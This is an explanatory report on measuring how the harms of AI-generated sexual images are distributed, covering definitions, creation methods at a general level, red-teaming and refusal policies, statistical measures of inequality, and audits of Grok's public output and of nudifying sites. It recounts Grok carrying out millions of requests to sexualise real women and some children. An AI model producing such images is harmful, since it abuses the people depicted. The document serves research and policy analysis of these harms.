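# Measuring how the harms of AI-generated sexual images fall across demographic groups

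## Image-based abuse and what generative AI changed

Image-based sexual abuse means taking, making, stealing or sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, or threatening to share one. The legal scholars McGlynn and Rackley (2017) developed the concept in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* to replace "revenge porn", which describes only one motive and one kind of offender. A hacker who sells stolen photographs is not taking revenge, and neither is a stranger who films up a woman's skirt. The word "porn" also suggests that the person pictured chose to appear.

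Taking includes secret filming, upskirting and recording sexual assaults. Stealing includes hacking phones and cloud accounts to get images, and creating includes fabricating or altering a picture. Sharing includes both posting an image for the first time and forwarding it. McGlynn and Rackley also count the websites that host such images as distributors, because the harm would be much smaller without those sites. In all of these forms, consent applies to a particular act. A woman who sends her partner a nude photograph has agreed to let only him see it, and the picture is still private when he passes it on.

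Researchers and regulators differ on which acts count as image-based abuse, which affects every figure they publish. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) defines the abuse broadly enough to include pressuring people for images and sending unwanted ones, but its survey of more than 16,000 adults in 10 countries left both out. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2024), recognises creation, sharing and threats as the main forms, but its complaints scheme does not cover creation alone. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself on a colleague's laptop could therefore be counted in a survey but not in the regulator's caseload.

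### Synthetic images, sextortion and images of children

A synthetic intimate image is a nude or sexual image of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Journalists usually call it a deepfake, a word that comes from a 2017 Reddit community. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that activists object to the longer phrase "deepfake pornography" for the same reason that McGlynn and Rackley objected to "revenge porn". People faked sexual images before they had AI tools, and McGlynn and Rackley already had a category for "sexualised photoshopping", which they included because a doctored picture is likely to cause many of the same harms as a genuine one.

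Sextortion is a threat to release an intimate image, real or synthetic, usually to obtain money, more images, sex or some other act. NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025 (NCMEC, 2026). In June 2023 the FBI's *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* described offenders who turned victims' social media photographs into explicit images, then demanded either payment or real sexual images.

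Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, depicts the sexual abuse of a person under 18. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, point to two differences from the adult category: CSAM is never consensual, and some definitions do not require a real child. A synthetic nude of a real fifteen-year-old is both a synthetic intimate image and CSAM, and a classmate who threatens to post it also commits sextortion. A picture of an invented child can still be CSAM, but it depicts no real person whose gender or race could be recorded. It may still have victims, because models trained on abuse imagery revictimise the survivors in that imagery.

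| Category | Needs AI? | Needs a real, identifiable person? | Needs an image to exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based sexual abuse | No | Yes | No, a threat is enough |
| Synthetic intimate image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sextortion | No | Yes | No |
| AI-generated CSAM | Yes | Not under every definition | Yes |

### How people make synthetic images

Face-swapping came first. The software transfers one person's face onto an existing picture or film of somebody else. Early programs located landmarks on the face and warped it to fit, while later ones learn a representation of the face and redraw it to match the lighting of the scene. Reddit users were putting celebrities' faces on porn performers' bodies this way in 2017. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) notes that the tools of that period required expertise, so few people could use them. A face swap also requires a sexual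 image of someone other than the target. *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow, 2026) reports that the body typically belongs to a sex worker who never agreed to this use. Such an image has two victims, and counting victims by their faces misses the person whose body was used.

Editing starts from an ordinary photograph of the target. The main technique is inpainting, in which a model replaces a selected region with new content that fits the surroundings. Photo editors use it to remove a passer-by from a holiday picture. When the region is clothing, the result shows the target's real face on an invented body, often against a real background. Newer models can also place the person in a new scene or turn a single photograph into a short video.

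The remaining route is fine-tuning, or training a general image model further on pictures of one person until it can draw that person on request. Most people who do this use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on file and leaves the original model unchanged. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer can be enough. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, nearly all on one hosting platform, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. For ethical reasons they ran none of the models, but they inferred from names, tags and descriptions that many were meant for sexual use. The number of images people have made with these models is unknown.

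Undressing people in photographs is only one way generative AI is used to make sexual content. Cui and colleagues collected material from a request board on 4chan for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 synthetic sexual items. Of these, 13,539 were images with fully generated scenes, 8,203 were videos, and 2,363 were photographs in which only part, such as the clothing, had been changed. The split is approximate because automatic detectors did most of the sorting, and private use on a phone may differ from what appears on one anonymous board.

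AI image editing made the biggest difference to who can become a victim. Without it, an abuser needed either an intimate image of the target, usually obtained through a relationship, a hidden camera, theft or coercion, or the skill and source material to fabricate one. Celebrities were easier targets for fabrication because so many pictures of them are available. An editing model has already learned from its training images what bodies look like and how to blend new content into a photograph, so the user needs only one clothed picture of the target, perhaps from a school yearbook. Never having taken a nude photograph therefore no longer offers the partial protection it once did. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 websites offering nudifying tools, which produce an undressed version of a clothed person, and concluded that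 users needed no technical or Photoshop skill.

The 4chan data fit this account. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the items depicted non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of venue, since a leading site in the earlier research allowed only celebrity content and the 4chan board had no such rule.

Generative AI gave abusers access to more victims, but unevenly. The imbalance can begin with how a tool is designed, before anyone uses it. Ding and colleagues report that a 2019 undressing app could not generate images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. Five years later, 19 of the 20 websites that Gibson and colleagues studied specialised in undressing women, and only half mentioned that users should have the subject's consent.

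### Depicted person, requester, developer, host

The depicted person is the person shown in the image, and the requester asks for it. The model developer trains the system that produces it. The hosting platform makes a model, a tool or the finished image available to others. Ding and colleagues divide the surrounding technology into 11 categories, including search engines, app stores and payment processors, but these four roles are enough to identify who could have prevented a given image.

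The four roles do not always belong to separate parties. On the 4chan board, requesters post a photograph and other users run the software. The most active of these users produced 780 items. In the Grok episode around the start of 2026, one corporate group was both developer and host. Users of the social network X used its in-house chatbot to edit pictures of women and girls, and the results appeared in the replies.

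A developer's ability to intervene depends on how it releases the model. Users reach a closed model through the company's website or interface, so the company can inspect prompts and block outputs. With an open model, users download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't see prompts or outputs. Hawkins and colleagues note that output filters often fail because users can run the model without them. A hosting platform can still remove the file, but copies may survive elsewhere.

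Each role also leaves a different kind of evidence. Researchers can survey depicted people, but only about images they know about, and the FBI reports that many victims learned of a fake from somebody else. A company's logs record requests but may hold little reliable information about the person in the uploaded photograph. Hosting platforms can count files and downloads, but these counts don't correspond to the number of victims or images.

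### Which harms need generative AI?

A central case in the survey literature is a man who posts nude photographs that his former girlfriend once sent him. Umbach and colleagues found that most victims named a current or former partner as the perpetrator. Posting real photographs does not require an image generator, so these cases would continue even if every image model refused every sexual request.

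Someone can now upload a clothed photo of a stranger and ask a chatbot to put her in a bikini. A patient person with Photoshop could have made the same edit in 2005, but few people would have spent an afternoon on a stranger. AI makes such edits quick enough to produce in volume. It is harder to say whether the result is an intimate image. Under the Australian statute, as eSafety summarises it, an image qualifies if it shows private parts, private activity or a person without attire of religious or cultural significance, and a bikini edit may show none of these. McGlynn and Rackley prefer a flexible test based on whether an image exploits someone's sexual identity, and they warn that a "sexually explicit" standard would exclude upskirting pictures of women in underwear. By their reasoning, a sexualised bikini edit is an intimate image, since the woman chose neither the exposure nor the audience.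 That seems the better answer, though it makes classification depend on context. Culture complicates classification further. Matlach and colleagues report several documented cases in which people used nudifying tools to remove Muslim women's hijabs, an edit that a nudity detector would not flag. Anyone counting synthetic images has to decide how to classify these cases first, and the totals may change a great deal depending on the decision.

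Finally, a blackmailer may threaten to send a teenage boy's classmates a sexual fake of him that does not exist. Such bluffs predate AI, and Stay Safe Online, a US public information site, lists false claims to hold an image among the ways sextortion begins. Generative AI makes the bluff far more believable, because even a boy who has never taken a nude picture can no longer dismiss it. English law covers such threats, and prosecutors need not prove that the image exists for the offence of *Sharing or threatening to share intimate photograph or film*. Because no model received a request and no platform hosts a file, the case is missing from image counts and company logs, and it comes to light only if the victim tells someone. The harm depends on the public knowing what image models can do, and no safeguard inside a model can prevent it.

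### Evaluations, red-teaming and refusal policies

For the harms that do pass through a model, developers have three main tools. In a safety evaluation, evaluators submit a planned set of requests, record how the model responds to each, and report a result such as the compliance rate, the proportion of harmful requests it carries out. Mai and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to produce nude images, and 70% complied. In red-teaming, testers behave as a determined abuser would and change their approach as they go, looking for failures that a fixed list of requests would miss. A refusal policy sets out which requests the model should decline, and developers enforce it through training and filters on prompts and outputs. A lenient policy lets more abuse through, but a rule strict enough to stop every bikini edit would also block a swimwear retailer preparing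 a catalogue.

A successful test in this field can create the abuse it is meant to detect. An evaluator who gets a model to undress a photograph of a real person has made a synthetic intimate image, and if the person is a child, the evaluator has probably committed a serious crime. The United Kingdom has legislated for authorised testing, but Mai and colleagues report that the scheme is not yet operating, and the United States has no equivalent. Researchers therefore rely on stand-ins, such as consenting adults in place of victims, or adult nudity in place of CSAM. Mai and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to real abuse. The choice of stand-ins also affects demographic comparisons, because an evaluator whose volunteers are all young white women learns little about how the model handles photographs of anyone else.

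## What it means for harm to be unequally distributed

The claim that women bear most of the harm from synthetic images can refer to the number of images, the number of victims or the amount of suffering. Women's share can differ across these three measures, even in the same population. Epidemiologists and criminologists faced this problem long before nudifying tools existed, and most of the measures below come from their fields.

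### Units and denominators

Suppose a pupil uploads a classmate's photograph to a nudifying tool five times in one evening and gets 20 pictures back. An analyst could count one depicted person, one event, five requests or 20 images. Published studies also count different things. Umbach and colleagues counted people, while *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted requests on an online marketplace, of which 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Hawkins and colleagues counted models, each of which can produce any number of images. To convert one of these counts into another, an analyst would need to know how many requests or images each depicted person accounts for.

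The rule for what counts as harm matters as much as the unit. The official measure of violence from the Crime Survey for England and Wales leaves out threats, robbery and sexual violence. Using the same survey answers, Davies, Obolenskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Definition and Measurement of Violence in the Crime Survey*, added these and crimes that mix violence and property offences, and the share of violence experienced by women rose from 39% to 58%.

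An analyst turns a count into a rate by dividing it by the number of people who could have been affected over a stated period. Lifetime questions normally cover more years for older respondents. For synthetic images this difference largely disappears, because the tools are so new that a 60-year-old and a 20-year-old could have been targeted only in the same few years. A lifetime figure that combines synthetic images with older forms of abuse therefore gives older respondents extra years of exposure for only some of the harms it counts.

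### Shares, rates and comparisons

Suppose two groups have N₁ and N₂ members, of whom v₁ and v₂ are victims. Let x₁ and x₂ be the number of images, requests, events or people counted in each group.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share | x₁ ÷ (x₁ + x₂) |
| Prevalence | p₁ = v₁ ÷ N₁ |
| Rate ratio | p₁ ÷ p₂ |
| Absolute difference | p₁ − p₂ |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)] |

A group's share of victims does not account for the group's size. If a minority makes up 5% of a population and 15% of its victims, most victims belong to the majority, but members of the minority face more than three times the risk that members of the majority do. This relative risk is the ratio of the two groups' shares of victims divided by the ratio of their sizes: (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 3.4. The calculation works only for shares of victims, since a share of images has no fixed relation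 to the number of people in them. Shares also have to add up to 100%, so one group's share can rise while its members become safer. If total victims fall from 1,000 to 500 and female victims fall from 900 to 475, women's share rises from 90% to 95%.

Prevalence accounts for group size, but a figure for a whole population is an average dominated by large groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that gets all 90 cases from one group right and all 10 from another wrong, for an overall accuracy of 90%. Prevalence also counts a person once, whether someone made one image of her or a thousand.

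Whether inequality appears to be shrinking can depend on whether it is measured as a ratio of rates or as an absolute difference. In the United States, prostate cancer mortality fell among both black and white men between 1990 and 2005. Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, calculated that the black rate rose from 2.18 to 2.38 times the white rate, while the gap shrank from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000. Obesity showed the reverse pattern. As it spread among American men, the ratio between the less and the more educated fell from 1.60 to 1.41, but the difference grew from 5.2 to 7 percentage points. The obesity pattern is especially relevant while nudifying tools are spreading, because a falling ratio could accompany a growing number of extra victims in the group already worse off. A ratio also doesn't show scale, since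 a value of 10 can mean 10% against 1%, or ten people in a million against one. *Seven mistakes and potential solutions in epidemiology* recommends publishing the underlying rates along with both comparisons, which removes most of the risk of misleading readers.

Ratios also depend on whether the analyst counts failures or successes. If a model complies with 2% of requests to undress women and 1% of requests to undress men, the failure rate for women is twice the rate for men. The refusal rates are 98% and 99%, a ratio of almost exactly 1. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* describes a similar complication for health variables that have an upper and a lower limit. For abuse, the failure rate is the better choice because it is proportional to the harm. If the compliance rate doubles, the same set of requests produces twice as many images.

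The odds ratio avoids that problem because switching from failures to successes inverts it. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% risk corresponds to odds of 0.25. Researchers report odds ratios mainly because they are produced by logistic regression, a common way of adjusting for age and other characteristics. Odds ratios are also the only valid relative measure for a traditional case-control study, which might recruit victims through a helpline and compare them with people who are not victims.

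Readers tend to mistake an odds ratio for a rate ratio. Gallis and Turner (2019) illustrate the difference in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* with a trial in which 73.8% of people who received a subsidy took a malaria test, compared with 51% of those who received none. The first group was 1.45 times as likely to take the test, but the odds ratio was 2.7. The two ratios are nearly equal when an outcome affects fewer than about 10% of people. Risks of 3% and 2% give a rate ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 1.52, whereas risks of 30% and 20% give 1.5 and 1.71. The confusion therefore matters little for synthetic images alone, which few adults report, but more for image-based abuse as a whole, which Umbach and colleagues found among more than one in five respondents.

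American news reports made this mistake when they said that doctors in a medical study were only 60% as likely to refer women and black patients for a heart procedure as men and white patients. White House officials held meetings about the study. According to California Healthline's *Minority Health*, the researchers and the journal's editors later agreed that the odds ratios had led the media to overstate the disparity. *Science Journalism and How To Present Probabilities* gives the referral rates as 90.6% for white men and 84.7% for women and black patients, a rate ratio of about 0.93.

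### Ten men and one woman

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, ten men each appear in one synthetic intimate image over a year. One woman appears in 1,000 such images, and nobody else appears in any.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 10 | 1 |
| Share of victims | 10 ÷ 11 = 90.9% | 1 ÷ 11 = 9.1% |
| Images | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of images | 10 ÷ 1,010 = 1.0% | 1,000 ÷ 1,010 = 99.0% |
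| Prevalence | 1% | 0.1% |
| Images per resident | 0.01 | 1 |

A support service that wants to know who might seek its help can use the woman's 9.1% share of victims. Her 99.0% share of images is the probability that an image drawn at random from the town's total shows a woman, which is useful to a moderator who has to review the files. Neither share measures a resident's own risk. Prevalence measures that risk, and it shows that men are ten times as likely as women to be victims (odds ratio 10.1, absolute difference 0.9 percentage points).

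A newspaper could accurately report either the 99% figure or the tenfold ratio. It would be wrong to infer from the 99% figure that women in the town face a high risk, or from the tenfold ratio that men suffer most of the harm.

The image total is also hard to estimate because one person accounts for nearly all of it. A survey of a random tenth of the residents would miss her nine times out of ten, and the estimate would then be zero images of women. If the survey included her, her thousand images would be multiplied by ten, giving an estimate of 10,000.

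### Burden

To compare total harm, an analyst needs group size, prevalence, repetition and severity in one formula:

**B = N × p × k × s**

N is the number of people in the group, p is prevalence, k is the mean number of events per victim and s is the mean severity of an event. Multiplying N by p gives the number of victims, multiplying that by k gives the number of events, and multiplying that by s gives the total harm. Three invented groups show how the ranking can change from one step to the next.

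| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members (N) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Prevalence (p) | 6% | 3% | 20% |
| Victims | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Events per victim (k) | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Events | 1,200 | 1,800 | 300 |
| Severity per event (s) | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Burden (B) | 6,000 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Burden per member | 0.60 | 0.36 | 3.60 |

Group A has twice as many victims as Group B, but B has more events in total because the number of events per victim (k) is three times as high. When events are weighted by severity, A has the higher total again. Group C ranks last on all three totals, although its members face the highest risk and, on average, six times as much harm as members of A.

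Official crime figures show how much k can matter. The UK's Office for National Statistics caps the number of violent offences it counts against any one victim, which makes the yearly totals more stable. Walby, Francis and Phoenix (2026), in *Re-sexing violent crime*, found that the cap, set at the 98th percentile, removes 39% of violence against women and 26% of violence against men. For serious domestic violence, it removes 59% for women and 5% for men. Women are the victims in 45% of violent crimes without the cap, and these percentages imply a share of about 40% with it. An earlier rule stopped counting at five offences per victim; Lancaster University reported that lifting it raised the count of violent crimes by 60% overall and by 70% for those against women. In the imaginary town, a cap of five would cut the woman's share of images from 99% to 33%. Walby and colleagues show that averaging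 over three or four years also smooths the trend, without discarding offences against the most frequent victims.

Severity is harder to handle because it has no natural unit. The formula assumes that an event of severity 6 does three times the damage of one of severity 2, which no questionnaire can establish precisely. Leaving severity out doesn't solve the problem because it sets s to 1 for everyone, even though Umbach and colleagues found that women reported greater harm than men despite similar prevalence.

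The average severity, s, must also be taken over events rather than victims. Suppose one victim suffers a single event of severity 10 and another suffers nine events of severity 2, for a combined harm of 28. Averaged over the ten events, s is 2.8, and two victims × five events per victim × 2.8 gives the correct total. Averaged over the two victims, s is 6 and the formula gives 60. A survey that asks people only about their most significant experience can lead to a similar error, because the analyst has no severity scores for their other events.

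Severity may also depend on repetition. A thousand images probably do not hurt the woman in the town a thousand times as much as one image would. Suppose one image causes one unit of harm. If harm grows with the square root of the number of images, she suffers about 32 units and the ten men suffer 10 in total. If harm instead grows by one unit with each tenfold increase in images, she suffers 4 units, less than the men's combined 10. We cannot tell from the image count alone which of these is closer to the truth.

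### Which distribution is worse?

Suppose a developer can afford one new safeguard, which would halve the harm in one of the three groups. Protecting Group A would prevent 3,000 units of harm, Group B 1,800 and Group C 900. Someone who wants to minimise total harm protects A. This choice rests on what the philosopher Parfit calls the Principle of Utility in *Equality or Priority?*: it is in itself better if people are better off. The principle treats a unit of suffering as equally important whoever bears it. This puts small groups at a disadvantage. Members of C are in far more danger than anyone else, but protecting them prevents the least total harm because there are only 500 of them.

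A developer who looks first at the risk of the worst-off group protects C. Applied strictly, this rule also has a drawback, because the developer would protect C even if A had ten million members. Harper and colleagues say the underlying disagreement is about whether groups or individuals should count equally. Inequality in life expectancy between US counties rose by 21% over three decades when every county had the same weight, but fell by 10% when counties were weighted by population. The first measure counted each resident of a small Vermont county roughly 500 times as much as a resident of Los Angeles County.

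Prioritarianism, which Parfit calls the Priority View, lies between these positions: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." In simplified form, a prioritarian multiplies each person's harm by a weight that is larger for people who are worse off, then adds up the results. If every weight is 1, the result is total harm. In the example, the developer should protect C if harm to C's victims deserves more than 3.3 times the weight of harm to A's victims. Otherwise, the developer should protect A. Parfit offers no formula for the weights and says that people must use their judgement.

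His view is about how well off each person is in absolute terms. He compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. A victim in Group C therefore gets no extra weight just for belonging to that group, and a victim in Group A whose life is equally bad has an equal claim. Priority also depends on whether the analyst looks at a person's whole life or her present condition. If whole lives count, a woman in long-term poverty who appears in one fake probably has priority over a wealthy actor who appears in a thousand, even if the actor is suffering more this year.

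Inequality statistics can include such weights implicitly. Harper and colleagues consider four groups of equal size with smoking rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The Index of Disparity, which averages each group's distance from the best rate, falls by 11% when the rate drops by ten percentage points in either of the two groups that smoke most. The mean log deviation falls by 16% if the same drop occurs in the worst group, but by only 5% if it occurs in the second worst. An analyst who chooses the mean log deviation therefore gives priority to the worst-off group, perhaps without realising it.

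Equality between groups is a separate aim. If it were the only aim, the developer could achieve it by raising the burden per member in A and B to the level of C, which would add 62,400 units of harm and benefit no one in C. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that if inequality is bad in itself, then making the better-off worse off must be an improvement in at least one respect. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) raises the same objection to fairness measures for AI systems, though it allows that indirect benefits might sometimes justify levelling down. Even a routine statistic can improve when harm increases. In the smoking example, if the third group's rate rises from 30% to 40%, the Index of Disparity goes up by 11% when measured from the best group but down by 7% when measured from the population average.

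Philosophers still disagree about how damaging the objection is. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist it without seriously revising their view. One common defence is that levelling down is still worse overall, because equality is only one value among several. Parfit (2012) replied that this is not enough, because a moral theory should also give a plausible account of which facts can make an outcome better.

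Egalitarians can avoid the objection by taking what Parfit calls the deontic view, that inequality is objectionable when it results from unjust treatment. On this view, people who are worse off can claim to be raised to the others' level without claiming that anyone should be lowered. Unjust treatment seems the better reason for a developer to care about a gap in protection. If a model refuses to undress men but undresses women on request, women have a complaint against the company even if few users ask. If the model protects everyone equally well but abusers target women more often, the company has not treated women worse. The argument for giving women extra protection then has to rest on total harm or on priority for the badly off.

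## Counting images and requests

In nearly every count of synthetic intimate images, most of the images show women. These counts measure women's share of the content in one place, such as a website or a chatbot's replies, and most lack the denominator needed to calculate anyone's risk.

Sensity, a detection company then called Deeptrace, found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019. It classed 96% as pornographic, and the videos it examined on dedicated pornographic sites all showed women. Security Hero, a consumer-security website, counted 95,820 videos in 2023 and classed 98% as pornographic. Security Hero's count is also the source of the often repeated figure of 99%, which papers describe in different ways. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) gives it as the share of deepfake videos on pornographic platforms that depict women. *How sexually explicit deepfakes undermine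 democracy and women's role in the EU* (Döll, 2024) gives it as the share of "those targeted" who were women or girls. A count of videos supports only the first description, because one person can appear in many videos. At its peak in 2023, the forum MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The 99% figure also leaves out still pictures, which are what most nudifying tools produce.

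### Grok's public images

The largest audits concern Grok, the chatbot that X users asked to undress women in public replies. Interest surged on 31 December 2025, when X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues reported in the New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

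Three organisations analysed samples of this output. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a lightweight version of Google's Gemini model to label 20,000 images by the apparent gender, age and clothing of the person shown. The Times ran two models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images. It counted 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

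| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sampled from | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | A sexual image containing a woman | A person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
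| Result | 53% of images; 81% of these showed women | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Part of the gap between CCDH's 65% and the Times's 41% arises because CCDH counted men, women and children, while the Times counted only images containing women. If women appeared in 81% of CCDH's sexualised images, as they did in AI Forensics' category of minimal attire, sexualised images of women would make up about 53% of all the images Grok posted. That would close about half of the gap. The rest probably comes from the definitions, because CCDH counted anyone in swimwear and the Times describes its own estimate as conservative. AI Forensics' percentages imply that 43% of images showed women in minimal attire, which is close to the Times's figure. Some of that agreement must be coincidence, since most of the AI Forensics sample predates the surge and the two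 studies used different definitions.

The main CCDH figure has little sampling error. A random sample of 20,000 puts the total between 2.97 and 3.03 million with 95% confidence, if the labels are right. The number of those images that were abuse is much less certain, because CCDH did not analyse the prompts or the original photographs. As The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images in just 11 days* explains, CCDH could not separate edited photographs from invented scenes, or tell whether a picture was already sexualised or whether the person in it had consented. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) also notes that CCDH gave no number for images made without consent. The total would include sexualised images of invented women and those a woman made by asking Grok to restyle her own beach photograph.

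The other two audits did not check consent either, though Bouchaud has some indirect evidence. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Only about a quarter of the mentions were requests for images, and the rest included ordinary questions. Most people who asked for edits were therefore probably working on somebody else's post, but this doesn't show who was in the photograph or what they had agreed to.

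The 81% figure reflects both how often Grok depicted women and how often it showed them in minimal attire. Women appeared in 74% of the AI Forensics images that contained a person. Assuming one person per image, Grok produced 2.8 images of women for every image of a man, and about 60% of the images of women and 40% of the images of men showed minimal attire, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 4.3 to 1, which corresponds to 81%. Most of the imbalance therefore came from whom users chose to depict. Some of the images of men were presumably jokes in the style of Musk's bikini picture. The sample cannot show whether Grok refused more requests about one gender, because refused requests left no images to collect.

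Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images. Across images of every kind, the six public figures Grok depicted most often were all men, among them Donald Trump, Musk and Lionel Messi. Bouchaud also estimated the gender of requesters. Among those whose profile picture showed a face, software classified 83.1% as male, and among those with a recognisable first name, 83.5% had a typically male one. Each method covered fewer than a third of requesters.

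### A decoy image editor

Grok's output shows only the requests that Grok carried out. Bouchaud and Semenzin instead recorded what users asked for. They set up image-editing demos on Hugging Face, the dominant platform for sharing open-source AI models, and logged submissions for a week. Nothing in the demos' branding suggested sexual use. The demos never produced an image and showed every user a generic error message. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. They classified these with Google's Gemma model and checked a subset by hand.

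Each published percentage has its own base. Multiplying them out gives these approximate numbers:

| Submissions | Published percentage | Number | Share of all 1,081 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all submissions | 789 | 73% |
| Requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| Such requests aimed at women | 95% of the 655 | 622 | 58% |
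| Sexual requests aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
| Requests involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all submissions | 39 | 3.6% |

These bases are easy to confuse. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), a policy brief on European legislators, cites the 95% for women and the 6.7% for children as if both were shares of "sexualization attempts". The 6.7% is a share of all sexual requests, including those that did not target anyone in the uploaded picture.

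Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because tools advertised for sexual use would attract more of it. That is reasonable for other demos on Hugging Face but not for image editing in general, since people whose requests a mainstream product refuses have good reason to seek an unmoderated one. The log also held no accounts or network addresses, so the number of people behind the 1,081 submissions is unknown. Removing duplicates helps only a little, because a user who gets an error message may reword the request and try again. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictured people were real.

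The small number of recognisable people fits the Grok data better than the 4chan data, where Cui and colleagues found celebrities in about 44% of items. Famous faces may be more common on 4chan because it is an anonymous board where strangers show off their work to each other, while someone using an editor alone can choose a person only he knows.

### What automatic labels get wrong

In the Grok and Hugging Face audits a model decided who counted as a woman. Suppose the model mislabels a proportion e of women as men and the same proportion of men as women. If the true share of women is w, the audit will report:

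**w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e**

If the true share of women is 99% and 4% of labels are wrong, the reported share is 95%. Such errors lower the reported share because there are far more women than men to mislabel. In the Hugging Face data, 33 of the 655 requests to sexualise a pictured person were not counted as targeting women. A 4% error rate alone would put about 26 requests targeting women in that group. The gap between Security Hero's 99% and the 95% on Hugging Face is therefore too small to show that men have become more common targets.

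Neither AI Forensics report gives separate error rates for women and men. Bouchaud says that a manual check of 100 Grok images confirmed the proportions, but a sample that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The direction of the imbalance is therefore reliable, but the exact percentages may be off by several points.

The labels also record how a person looks in the finished image. Bouchaud acknowledges, in discussing the requesters, that such methods treat gender as binary and infer it from imperfect clues. A trans woman may be counted as either gender depending on the picture, and a non-binary person has no category. The labels may also misdescribe the real person because an editing model can change someone's body, hair and apparent age along with the clothes. The median apparent age was 22.5 for depicted women and 31.5 for depicted men. Users may have picked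 younger women, Grok may have made women look younger, or Gemini may have judged their ages differently. Comparing the results with the original photographs would help separate these explanations.

Errors in estimating age distort a count most when the group being counted is small. If 100 of 20,000 images show children and a model wrongly labels 1% of the adults as children, the audit will contain 199 false cases and at most 100 true ones. If the model slightly overestimated ages instead, it would miss many of the real cases. Gemini classified 2% of the AI Forensics images, or about 400, as showing people aged 18 or younger, a cut-off that includes some adults. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and identified 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range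 of about 19,000 to 28,000, without accounting for mistakes about age.

### Websites and downloadable models

Studies of tools measure which tools are available. Gibson and colleagues found that 19 of 20 nudifying websites specialised in women, but their count gave a site with a handful of customers the same weight as one with a million. Developers who build tools only for women's bodies probably do so because they expect customers to pay for them, so women's share of images reflects both supply and demand.

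Downloadable models give somewhat more direct evidence of who the victims are. Hawkins and colleagues found that 96% of the models they identified targeted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

These venues change quickly. Ding and colleagues cite a May 2025 report by 404 Media that Civitai, the platform that hosted most of those models, had banned content depicting real people. MrDeepfakes closed the same year, and Shultz reports that 4chan's request board shut down in May 2026 after its daily activity had nearly tripled. As such venues close, an audit of public sites will find less, even if people keep making the images on their own computers. Comparing the totals from successive audits is therefore a poor way to measure the trend.

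### Legislators

Parliaments publish lists of their members, so a researcher can search for every name and calculate prevalence separately for women and men. Shultz did this for Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank. In July 2026 he searched for 5,872 sitting members of the EU's 27 national parliaments on 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women in public life. He used Google's search tools and did not download any images. The search linked 147 members, 138 women and nine men, to such material.

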